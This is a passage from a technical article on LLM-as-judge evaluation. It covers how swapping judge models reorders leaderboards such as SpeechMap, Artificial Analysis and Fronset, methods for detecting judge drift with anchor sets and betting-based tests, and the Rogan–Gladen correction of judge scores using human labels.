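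GPT-4o called 63.76% of the answers complete, and Grok called 63.62% complete. The two shares are close because Grok rejected about 11,200 answers that GPT-4o had called complete and accepted about 10,400 that GPT-4o hadn't. Within individual models, these changes often didn't cancel. A model's score moved up or down by an average of 1.04 points, and the changes in score had a standard deviation of 1.81 points.

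Chance explains little of that. The average model has about 2,100 answers, and about 80 of them switched into or out of the complete category. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, the typical net change would be √80, or about 9 answers (0.4 points). Most of the remaining variation is judge-by-model interaction.

| Model | Complete, GPT-4o (%) | Complete, Grok 4.1 Fast (%) | Change (points) |
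|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 53.7 | 64.3 | +10.6 |
| Mistral Small (January 2025) | 62.7 | 70.4 | +7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.2 | 77.6 | +4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.9 | 29.0 | −5.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.5 | 74.6 | −8.0 |

Gemma 3 27B led Qwen 2.5 7B by 9.4 points with GPT-4o as the judge, but trails it by 3.0 points with Grok as the judge. Even an ordinary change of one point can move a model several places, because with 269 models on a 100-point scale, neighboring models can't be more than 0.4 points apart on average.

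The biggest gains went mostly to older, smaller models. SpeechMap attributes this to Grok counting garbled answers as compliance more often. Whether that makes Grok the better judge depends on what the score is meant to measure, and 60 reviewed answers are too few to show which judge is better across 269 models.

SpeechMap also ranks AI labs by the average of their models' scores, and this ranking changed less. Seven labs changed places, six by one place and the Allen Institute for AI by two, from 11th to 13th. Averaging helps when a change of judge raises some of a lab's scores and lowers others, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 all lost points. Anthropic's average fell from 42.9 to 39.3, the largest drop of any lab, but the lab dropped only one place.

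There is no sign that the new judge, an xAI model, favoured its maker. xAI kept its place and moved by no more than a point. Self-preference was a concern, especially as xAI had just lost first place to Mistral AI.

SpeechMap considers the shifts minor for its purpose of following trends over time. That seems fair, since relabelling everything prevents a false jump in the trend at the switch. The shifts are a bigger concern for someone comparing two particular models.

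### Six models under three judges

A small test for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, shows even more clearly why the offset is a poor guide. *Your benchmarks are lying to you, and your judge is to blame!* (Maple, 2026) compared six models on five scenarios for each of 11 agent skills, which are packaged instructions for a type of task. Three judges graded every run with the same rubric.

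| Model | Sonnet as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Opus 4.7 as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 94.5 | 89.2 | 96.5 | 93.4 |
| Composer | 90.5 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7 | 86.5 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.3 | 91.9 | 75.7 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 85.1 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Judge's average | 90.3 | 83.4 | 88.3 | |

The average scores that GPT-5.5 and Opus give differ by 4.9 points, but the two judges rank the six models identically. Sonnet's and Opus's averages differ by 2.0 points, but the two judges order five of the 15 pairs of models differently. Sonnet ranks GPT-5.5 fifth, while the other two judges rank it second. The three models in the middle have averages within 0.3 points of one another, so a very small difference in how judges score them relative to one another can change their order.

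Opus 4.7 scores 96.5 when it judges itself and 89.2 when GPT-5.5 judges it. Most of the 7.3-point gap arises because GPT-5.5 is a stricter judge overall, scoring the six models an average of 4.9 points lower than Opus does. The other 2.4 points are specific to Opus 4.7.

Maple's measure of self-preference has the same problem because it doesn't adjust for how strictly each judge scores overall. It compares a judge's score for itself with the average of the other two judges' scores, which gives +4.6 for Opus and −1.5 for GPT-5.5. On average, GPT-5.5 scored the six models 5.9 points lower than the other two judges did, but it scored itself only 1.5 points lower. Adjusting for each judge's overall strictness turns GPT-5.5's apparent bias against itself into a 4.4-point preference for itself, and reduces Opus's preference to 3.2 points.

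This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 favours its own work. It was relatively lenient with Composer too, so it may be hardest on the weaker models. The test has 55 scenarios and no confidence intervals, and differences of a few points could be noise.

Maple found that scores on skills requiring qualitative judgment can easily differ by 25 points between judges, and that one model's score on a single skill differed by 47. It recommends averaging several judges' scores and using yes/no criteria where possible, such as whether the agent deleted a file.

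### What moved six places on CrucibleBench

CrucibleBench became known for a model that moved six places in the ranking because of an LLM judge. The benchmark puts language models in a MUD, a kind of text-based game that dates from the 1970s, where they must win a character's trust or identify someone in disguise. Code produces most of the score, but two of the four scored dimensions depend heavily on an LLM classifier that labels what the model says.

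The six-place move came from removing those two dimensions from the score, not from swapping one judge for another, according to *Can a MUD evaluate LLMs?* by Davisb135, one of the benchmark's creators. Removing them dropped one frontier model from third to ninth of 13. The classifier belonged to the same family as that model, but Davisb135 doesn't regard this as proof of bias. The model could also have been good at whatever those dimensions measure, in which case removing them would lower its rank even with a perfect judge.

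A second judge agreed with the first on 85% of labels for one model but only 22% for another. On whether the player was probing for information relevant to its goal, the judges' overall agreement was barely better than chance (kappa of 0.04). The breakdown by model is more useful than the overall kappa because it shows which models' scores depend most on the choice of judge.

We can't tell from low agreement which way the score would move, though. If each judge finds probes in a different half of a model's turns, they disagree on every label but give the same total. Each model also had only 50 runs, and the top models' confidence intervals overlapped, so chance may account for some of the six places.

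Re-scoring saved games with a better judge wouldn't fully fix the ranking either. The classifier's labels also determine how much the game's characters trust or suspect the player, which affects what happens next. A different judge would have produced different games, so a fair comparison requires replaying them with the new judge.

### Grader changes at Artificial Analysis and Arena

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines results from several tests into a score out of 100. Its August 2026 update replaced three judges with GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-4o had judged Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions; Qwen3 235B had judged a long-document test; and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had judged AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis chose Luna for its agreement with human judgment, and reported that scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed largely the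 same.

Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but even a change that small can exceed the gap between neighbours. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a June copy of the leaderboard, lists 13 models between 61.4 and 51.5, and half of the gaps between neighbours are 0.4 points or less. Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points in August. A gain of that size would have moved the twelfth model on the June list to seventh if the other scores had not changed.

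A fourth test was also revised, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the judges. In addition, a change on a single test moves the index by only a fraction of that change. In one of the September versions, the three regraded tests made up 30% of the score. At that weight, a one-point change in the index would mean an average change of more than three points on those tests.

Luna is also one of the ranked models. Eleven days after the update, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had tied with Luna on 52 points, one point behind two much larger models. With scores that close, even a slight preference for its own answers could change Luna's rank. But on these tests Luna checks answers against a reference solution, so its preferences have less influence than they would in an open-ended comparison.

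Maintainers sometimes have to replace a judge because the model is deprecated. AA-Omniscience had three judges between January and August 2026, and the first replacement came after the original judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was deprecated. The judge for GDPval-AA changed for the same reason. In other cases, maintainers keep an older judge. Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1 on HealthBench, but it uses GPT-5.4 on the newer HealthBench Professional.

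In September it also switched to newer judge models for the panels that compare pairs of answers. Its version history mentions regrading all models after a later change to a physics test, but not after the panel change. A difference in severity between the old and new panels wouldn't affect pairwise verdicts, but if the older comparisons stayed in the data, the ratings could still mix the panels' preferences. A model whose style suited the old panel would then keep that advantage, while newer models would be judged by a panel with different preferences.

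Artificial Analysis later began fitting these comparisons with Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable verdicts. Suppose A's true chance of beating B is 80%, and judges report the opposite of the true result one time in ten. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74% of the comparisons, and Crowd-BT corrects for this pull toward 50%. The ratings shifted but the order largely stayed the same, as expected when the correction applies to all models alike.

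The same caution applies to scores from different organisations. Surge AI's GDP.pdf tests models on long professional documents. Surge uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, while Artificial Analysis runs the same test with Luna. The two organisations also give models the documents in different forms, and Artificial Analysis warns that its scores and Surge's aren't directly comparable.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a switch in October from simple rules to an LLM judge for detecting an agent's mistakes on the command line. The rules had counted correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed some real errors. Arena changed the formula for turning failures into a score at the same time, so comparing scores from before and after the switch can't isolate the judge's effect. It also renamed the measure from Bash Recovery to Bash Reliability, which discourages readers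 from treating the old and new scores as one series.

### Fronset's offsets and withheld ranks

A leaderboard can also use many judges, correct for each judge's severity, and publish a rank only when the score is precise enough. Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026) describes a leaderboard that does roughly this. Fronset sells an API that chooses models using these scores, so it has a commercial interest in them.

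Fronset's benchmark uses 26 judges and a table of 468 measured offsets. That is 18 per judge, so the offsets presumably also vary by type of task. Each score comes from one judge grading one output (*Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet*, 2026), so it is essential to add back a harsh judge's offset. Otherwise, the models that judge happens to grade would be penalised.

Fronset ranks a model on a task only if the 95% confidence interval for its average score extends no more than 0.2 points either way on a 10-point scale. Of 11,284 combinations of model and task, 8,401 fail this test, or 74%. How many judgments a model needs depends on how much its scores vary:

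judgments needed = (1.96 × standard deviation / 0.2)²

That is 96 judgments if the standard deviation is 1 point and 384 if it is 2 points. The ranked combinations average 83 judgments each, so many of the missing ranks may reflect too little data rather than poor or closely matched models.

Models that meet the threshold can still be too close to rank. If two models each have an interval of ±0.2 and their errors are independent, the interval for the gap between them is ±0.28. On language identification, three Nemotron models score 9.99, 9.94 and 9.91, all with intervals narrow enough to meet the threshold, and Fronset rightly doesn't call any of them better. But its general advice to treat overlapping intervals as ties is too cautious, because two intervals of ±0.2 overlap until the gap reaches 0.4, and any gap above 0.28 is already statistically significant.

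The larger problem is that an interval based on the spread of scores leaves out errors in the estimated offsets and judges' preferences for particular models. If one judge graded most of a model's outputs and the estimate of that judge's offset is wrong by 0.1, the model's average will be wrong by nearly as much, however many outputs the judge grades. Subtracting an offset also doesn't remove a judge's preference for a particular model. Averaging over 26 judges may partly cancel individual preferences, but it won't remove shared ones.

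Judges may share a preference related to answer length. On a document-analysis task, the answers they picked averaged 6,422 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), compared with 3,405 for the ones they passed over. On language detection, the picked answers were shorter, averaging 58 tokens compared with 268. Fronset treats this as a scoring bias, but a longer analysis might be better, and naming a language takes only a word or two. The figures can't show which explanation is right. If it is a bias, it becomes a judge-by-model interaction whenever some models habitually write more than others.

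The order in which answers are shown also affects their scores. In 54,334 judgments, the answer shown first averaged 7.87 and the one shown last averaged 7.73. That 0.14-point gap is most of the 0.2 points Fronset allows as a margin of error. Randomising the order would stop it from favouring any one model.

Fronset's quality scores also exclude failed attempts. GPT-6 Sol's score of 8.98 on one task averages only the 10% of attempts that returned an answer. On structured output extraction, Kimi K3 scores 9.60 and answers 76% of the time, while MiniMax M3 scores 9.36 and answers 58% of the time. If missing answers counted as zero, their averages would be about 7.3 and 5.4, and Kimi K3's lead would grow from 0.24 points to about 1.9. Fronset publishes the answer rates and recommends reading them alongside the scores.

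## Telling a changed judge from a changed model

The maintainers of those leaderboards chose when to replace a judge. But a provider can also update a judge model without announcing it, so a developer who tracks a product's score each week may see it fall for reasons unrelated to the product. It would be a serious mistake to roll back a sound model because the judge became harsher, or to blame the judge for a real decline.

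*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the model has changed. The judge keeps re-scoring a fixed set of anchor answers while it scores new ones, and a statistical test checks whether the anchor scores have shifted. The test stays valid however often its result is checked. The method works well when the judge's average score shifts. It can miss a change that doesn't shift the average, and it can't detect a judge that hasn't changed but no longer suits the models it scores.

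### Answers that only the judge can move

Li runs two monitors side by side. The main one follows the scores of new answers and raises an alarm when quality seems to fall. A cheap judge scores every answer, and to save money, a strong judge scores only about 30% of them. The second monitor follows the strong judge's scores on 200 anchors with human labels. After every fifth new answer, the strong judge re-scores one anchor picked at random.

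If the product gets worse, its new answers get worse, but the anchors and their labels stay the same. A lasting shift in the anchor scores must therefore come from the judge or its prompt. Because a change in the judge can set off both monitors, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set waiting period after the main monitor does. If only the main monitor has raised an alarm by the end of that period, the rule attributes the change to the product.

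Testing organisations check human examiners in much the same way. NAEP, a national assessment of American pupils, gives its current scorers some answers from an earlier assessment and compares the two sets of scores. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) found that agreement rates and t-tests on re-scored samples can be misleading. Regression to the mean could be one cause, and it is also a reason not to pick anchors by the old judge's scores.

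### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

The checks by Sunkavalli and by Zhang and Yang compare two known versions of a judge once. A monitor for unannounced changes has to check again and again, and an ordinary significance test isn't built for that. At the 5% level, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time if one runs it once. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows what happens when researchers repeat the test as data accumulate:

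| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If the number of checks is unlimited, a false alarm is certain. Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each check, about 1% if ten are planned. But this requires fixing the number of checks in advance, and a live monitor has no planned end.

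Li tested what the paper calls the industry default, a z-test on a rolling window of recent anchors, repeated after each new anchor. It raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams on one dataset and 67% on another. These rates are higher than Pocock's for a similar number of checks, probably because a rolling window drops old data, which creates new chances for a false alarm.

### Betting that the judge has changed

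Anytime-valid tests control the false-alarm rate no matter how often one checks the results. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain them as a betting game. A gambler starts with a balance of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and no strategy makes money on average. A large balance is therefore evidence that something has changed.

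Li's bets are about the gap between the judge's score y for an anchor and its human label h, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is first rescaled:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A g of 0.5 means that the judge and the human label agree. Let q be the original judge's average g over the whole anchor set. A bet that the judge has become harsher multiplies the balance by

e = 1 + λ(q − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet. It depends only on earlier anchors and is capped so that the balance can't go negative. A second bet, that the judge has become more lenient, uses g − q instead.

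Suppose q is 0.5, the balance is 20 and λ is 1.6. The judge now gives 0.50 to an anchor with a human label of 0.75:

g = (0.50 − 0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

e = 1 + 1.6 × (0.5 − 0.375) = 1.2

The balance rises to 24. If the judge then scores the next anchor 0.25 above its label and λ stays the same, the multiplier e is 0.8 and the balance falls to 19.2. For an unchanged judge, g averages q, so e averages exactly 1.

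If the judge hasn't changed, the gambler's expected balance therefore never exceeds 1, no matter when the gambler stops. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the balance reaches 100. The chance of ever reaching 100 can't be more than 1 in 100, or the expected balance would be above 1. With five rubrics and two directions there are ten bets, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 is at most 10%, the false-alarm rate Li chose.

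If every anchor had the gap in the first calculation, the balance would start at 1, grow by 20% with each anchor, and pass 100 at the 26th. With one anchor for every five new answers, that would take 130 new answers.

### Detection rates and delays

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant answers that people rated on five rubrics, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries rated on four. Each dataset supplied 1,498 items. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li simulated 60 streams per condition, each with 1,200 new answers and a change after the first 300.

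The judge changed in one of three ways. Switching to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. A stricter prompt for the same model lowered four of the five HelpSteer2 averages by 0.04 to 0.15, and the TL;DR averages by 0.10 to 0.23. The third change artificially lowered scores by 0.25 and added some noise.

The table also includes Page–Hinkley, an older method that adds up deviations over time. Li set its alarm threshold using 60 extra streams that contained no change. The numbers in brackets are median delays, measured in new answers.

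| Dataset and test | False alarms with no change | Gemini 3.5 Flash detected | Stricter prompt detected | Artificial drop detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, betting | 3% | 97% (498) | 97% (370) | 97% (120) |
| HelpSteer2, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% (555) | 65% (530) | 100% (295) |
| HelpSteer2, rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| TL;DR, betting | 3% | 83% (555) | 100% (205) | 100% (140) |
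| TL;DR, Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% (550) | 100% (248) | 100% (165) |
| TL;DR, rolling z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

The z-test's detection rate is the same for every type of change. On HelpSteer2, it raised an alarm in all 60 streams that contained a change, 16 times before the change and 44 times after it. It also raised an alarm in 45 of the 60 streams where nothing changed, so many of the 44 "detections" would probably have happened anyway.

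The betting test is slow to detect small changes. A delay of 498 answers amounts to about 100 re-scored anchors. With only 50 anchors, and one re-scored per 20 new answers, the test detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 7% of streams on either dataset.

### When the model gets the blame

A harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers, so the main monitor may raise an alarm too. If it does so long before the anchors reveal the change, a developer following Li's rule will wrongly conclude that the model changed. With the full anchor set and a waiting period of 50 answers, this happened in none of the 120 HelpSteer2 streams with the artificial drop. With only 50 anchors and one re-scored per 20 answers, it happened in 98.

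With the stricter prompt, extending the wait from 50 to 300 answers reduced the wrong verdicts on HelpSteer2 from 29 to 10 out of 120. On TL;DR, where the prompt changed the scores more, they fell from 5 to none.

Li also simulated a decline in the model by replacing some of its answers on one topic with poor ones. The method correctly attributed the decline to the model in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams, missed it in 17 and attributed it to the judge in 2. On TL;DR, it was right in 56. The full set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, and the anchors account for roughly a third of that.

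Switching to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge never caused the method to report a change in the model. That was partly guaranteed, because the main monitor detects only falling scores. But a lenient judge can hide a real decline in the model. Li's rule also attributes the change to the judge when both monitors raise an alarm close together, even if the model has declined too. A developer then still has to check the model with a corrected judge.

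### What the anchors miss

The anchor test tracks average scores, so it can miss changes in individual scores that reorder the models. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 3.1 Pro as the judge, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 moved by only 0.008, but 30% of the individual scores changed. Similarly, SpeechMap's overall average hardly moved when its ranking changed.

A judge can also change on only one type of answer, such as code. Li's main monitor tests each topic separately, because a pooled version never detected a mild decline confined to one topic. The anchor monitor pools all topics, so it has the same weakness. Splitting it into six topics would require 60 bets instead of 10, which would raise the alarm threshold from 100 to 600, and would leave each topic with a sixth of the anchors. Because the bets compound, a change that affected all topics equally would take roughly eight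 times as long to detect. Separate bets for each ranked model would slow detection similarly. No test on the anchors can detect a change in how the judge scores a kind of answer that the anchor set doesn't contain.

Late changes are also harder to detect. *E-detectors* (2022), a paper on detecting changes in a stream of data, explains that capping the chance of a false alarm for as long as a monitor runs typically makes later changes slower to detect. Li bases the size of each bet on the average of all earlier gaps. In Li's streams, the judge changed after only 60 re-scored anchors. If it changed after a thousand, the new gaps would at first barely move that average.

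The simulations also reused one stored score per answer from each judge, whereas a live judge's scores vary from call to call. A baseline from a single round of scoring would be slightly wrong, and a test that runs indefinitely may eventually flag that error as a change. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the error. The human labels can also go out of date if people's idea of a good answer changes.

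### What recalibration can't restore

Once the anchors show that the judge changed, the obvious next step is to adjust its scores. Li tested such an adjustment on the cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Li used 600 HelpSteer2 answers to fit a straight line that converts its scores to the strong judge's scale, then tested the line on another 600.

| Rubric | Cheap judge's average offset | Correlation with strong judge | Slope of the line | Reduction in error (RMSE) |
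|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.13 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 19% |
| Correctness | +0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 6% |
| Complexity | +0.16 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Verbosity | +0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 49% |

For helpfulness, the cheap judge was too generous but largely agreed with the strong judge about which answers were better, so its corrected scores are useful. For verbosity, the correction reduced the error much more, but the corrected scores are nearly useless. The line removed a large offset and pulled every score towards the average, which reduces error without adding information. The cheap judge's verbosity scores have a correlation of 0.23 with the strong judge's, so they account for about 5% of the variation (0.23²), and a straight-line correction cannot increase that share.

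### A judge that stays the same while models improve

A developer can avoid judge drift by keeping a fixed copy of an open-weight judge, but newer models' answers may be harder for it to judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in judges given extra training for the job in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

Singh and colleagues sorted models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the competition-style maths problems in a dataset called DeepScaleR, and a strong, mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained judges from three base models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using answers from either the weak or the strong group. They trained the judges to imitate correct verdicts, to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, or both. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. A judge got credit only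 if it picked the correct answer in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

All nine judges trained on weak-group answers did worse on strong-group answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The average drop was 3.6 points, but the base models fell by an average of 3.5 points without the training. The decline therefore doesn't show that the training had become outdated. Strong models' mistakes seem to be harder to spot.

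Comparing judges on the same answers gives better evidence. On strong-group answers, judges trained on that group beat those trained on the weak group by 0.3 to 7.6 percentage points, averaging 4.1. The largest gain was for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral judge, which scored 53.3% when trained on the weak group and 60.9% when trained on the strong group. The test used 2,500 pairs, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the gains were 1.3 to 4.4 points.

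Retraining did little harm to judges' performance on older answers. On the maths problems, judges trained on the strong group scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on weak-group answers than judges trained on the weak group. So a developer can usually re-score older answers with a retrained judge.

Singh and colleagues also tried a smaller update, giving an old judge one more round of training on strong-group answers. They conclude that this largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch, but their accuracy figures don't support that. Full retraining raised accuracy on strong-group answers by 7.0 points for the Llama judge, 4.3 for Ministral and 4.4 for Mistral. The extra round raised it by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7. Their chart appears to plot the extra round's gains as if they were the gaps that remained.

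Trained judges often had more trouble with new questions than with new models. They performed up to 10.2 points worse on maths problems they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to familiar ones. A developer who moves a trained judge to a new benchmark should therefore test it again.

The study didn't rank models, but it suggests how an unchanged judge could distort a ranking. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts every correct answer. If it also accepts 10% of the old model's wrong answers and 20% of the new model's, because those are more convincing, the old model scores 64% and the new one 68%. The new model leads by 4 points although both are equally accurate, and the anchors don't reveal the distortion because the judge hasn't changed.

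Detecting this requires human labels for new answers. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this at Netflix in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*. LLM judges there check short texts that explain why a viewer might like a title. Each week, people label about 300 of these texts, with extra weight on newly added titles. At least three raters label each text, and the majority label counts as correct. The system raises an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater against those labels. The standard deviation comes from the raters' own scores, so the judge has more room in weeks when people disagree more.

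The system raised no alerts during a five-week trial, so the trial doesn't show whether it would catch a judge that had become unsuitable. If agreement with fresh labels falls, the judge may have changed or the new answers may be harder to judge. Harder answers are the more likely cause if the judge's results on a fixed anchor set stay steady over the same weeks.

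## Correcting judge scores with human-labelled examples

Netflix's weekly labels show whether its judges still agree with people. Developers can also use labels like these to correct a judge's scores. People mark a few hundred answers that the judge has already scored, called the calibration set. The developer works out how often the judge was wrong on these answers, then uses a formula to adjust the model's score for that error rate.

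The correction removes the judge's average error, but it is often too imprecise to rank close models. With a plausible judge and 200 human labels, a corrected accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points. Averaging those labels and ignoring the judge would be more precise. A newer method, prediction-powered inference, is more precise than using the human labels alone, but it rarely halves the number of labels needed.

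### Working back from the judge's score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the correction for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Let θ be the model's true accuracy. The judge accepts correct answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly accepts incorrect ones at a rate of 1 − specificity. Its expected score p is therefore

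p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = θJ + (1 − specificity)

where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. This is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

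Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6, and it accepts 70% of a model's answers. The corrected accuracy is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6, or 66.7%. Other true accuracies would give these scores:

| True accuracy | Judge's expected score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |

This judge scores models too high if their true accuracy is below 75% and too low if it is above. At 75%, it wrongly rejects as many answers as it wrongly accepts, so the errors cancel. It also shrinks every gap between models to J times its true size, so a 2-point lead shows up as 1.2 points.

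If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the correction applies the same increasing linear function to every model's score, so it can't change their order. The correction can improve a ranking only when the error rates differ by model, and then each model needs its own human-labelled calibration set.

A judge can reverse the ranking of two models if its error rate differs between them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for a judge that answers yes/no questions itself and marks each model against its own answers. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. Model A gets those 80 and 10 more right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more right. The judge agrees with A on the 80 questions they both get right and the 10 they both get wrong, so A scores 90. B is more accurate but scores only 85, because the judge marks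 its 15 extra correct answers wrong.

High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. If a judge matches the true labels on a fraction a of a model's answers, its score for that model can be off by up to 1 − a in either direction. The judge is only guaranteed to rank two models correctly when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − a). At 85% agreement that is 30 points, and guaranteeing the order of two models 2 points apart requires agreement above 99% for both. Real judges usually do much better than this worst case. But when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which it is 79% accurate, the order of the top ten models changed considerably.

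### The margin of error

The corrected score depends on three estimates, and the error in each adds to its variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The first term is the sampling noise in the judge's score, where n is the number of test answers the judge marked. Judge calls are cheap, so a developer can usually make this term very small by increasing n.

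The second term comes from estimating specificity on the m₀ incorrect answers in the calibration set. Specificity applies only to incorrect answers, so this term matters less for accurate models. The third term comes from estimating sensitivity on the m₁ correct answers, and it matters more for accurate models.

Undoing the compression divides the variance by J², because stretching the scores back out also stretches their errors. The variance becomes 2.8 times as large when J is 0.6 and 25 times as large when J is 0.2.

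For the judge in the example, suppose the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers and the supply of test answers is unlimited. The variance is then

[0 + 0.333² × 0.21/100 + 0.667² × 0.09/100] / 0.36 = 0.00176

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 4.2 points, so the basic 95% interval is 66.7% plus or minus 8.2 points. Lee and colleagues recommend a version that adds one accepted and one rejected answer to each half of the calibration set, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. Here the adjusted interval runs from 58.8% to 75.8%.

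In simulations with the same sensitivity and specificity, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals built from the raw score almost never did, except where the raw score was close to the true accuracy.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so reducing it from 8.2 points to 1 takes about 13,500 labels. The margin is wider for the gap between two models. If each has its own 200 labels, it is 8.2 × √2, or 11.6 points. Each model would need about 6,800 labels for a 2-point gap to just reach significance.

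Choosing the mix of correct and incorrect answers can help a little. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot set of about ten answers of each kind, estimating the judge's error rates from it, and then dividing the remaining labels so that

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

In the example, this means about 85 incorrect and 115 correct answers, which barely changes the margin. For a model whose true accuracy is 90%, it means 50 incorrect and 150 correct answers, and the margin falls from 8.9 points to 7.5.

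Nobody knows whether an answer is correct until someone has labelled it, so finding 50 incorrect answers from a model that is right 90% of the time takes about 500 labels. Adaptive allocation is therefore most useful when a set of labelled answers already exists.

The same method extends to grades, using a table that shows how often the judge gives each grade to answers that deserve a given grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades when reviewing 1,000 papers on a six-point scale. People would have given 250 papers a "weak accept". The judge gave it to 312, and the correction lowered that to 265. But a six-point scale has 30 error rates to estimate instead of two, and the corrected counts varied more from run to run than the raw ones. Continuous scores need different methods.

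### When human labels alone are better

The developer could instead use the 200 labels on a random sample of the test answers and report the share that people marked correct. If the true accuracy is 66.7%, that share has a margin of error of 6.5 points, compared with 8.2 for the corrected judge score.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the human labels alone are more precise at every level of model accuracy. If both are 90%, the correction is more precise for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%.

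None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier to judge. The Arena test covered only comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, an old and fairly weak model, so the result might differ for comparisons between current models.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the correction improves a ranking. They used human votes on six models from 2023 and scored each model by its win rate against random opponents. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of a model's votes to estimate the judge's error rates and applied the correction to the judge's verdicts on the other 90%. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is more than the 5.8-point gap between the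 closest two models in the human ranking.

The table shows how often other judges put all six models in the same order as the voters.

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction improved Gemini's ranking only slightly. Gemini's raw scores reversed one of the 15 pairs every time, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.867. The corrected scores reversed 0.8 pairs on average, for a mean tau of 0.891, so the correction mostly replaced a consistent mistake with random ones.

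GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so the correction mainly added noise. Using 40% of the votes for calibration made the corrected scores better than the raw scores from the same splits, but raw scores from a larger test set still did best, at 86%. A developer needs a fair number of human labels to tell whether their judge already ranks models well.

### Using the labels twice

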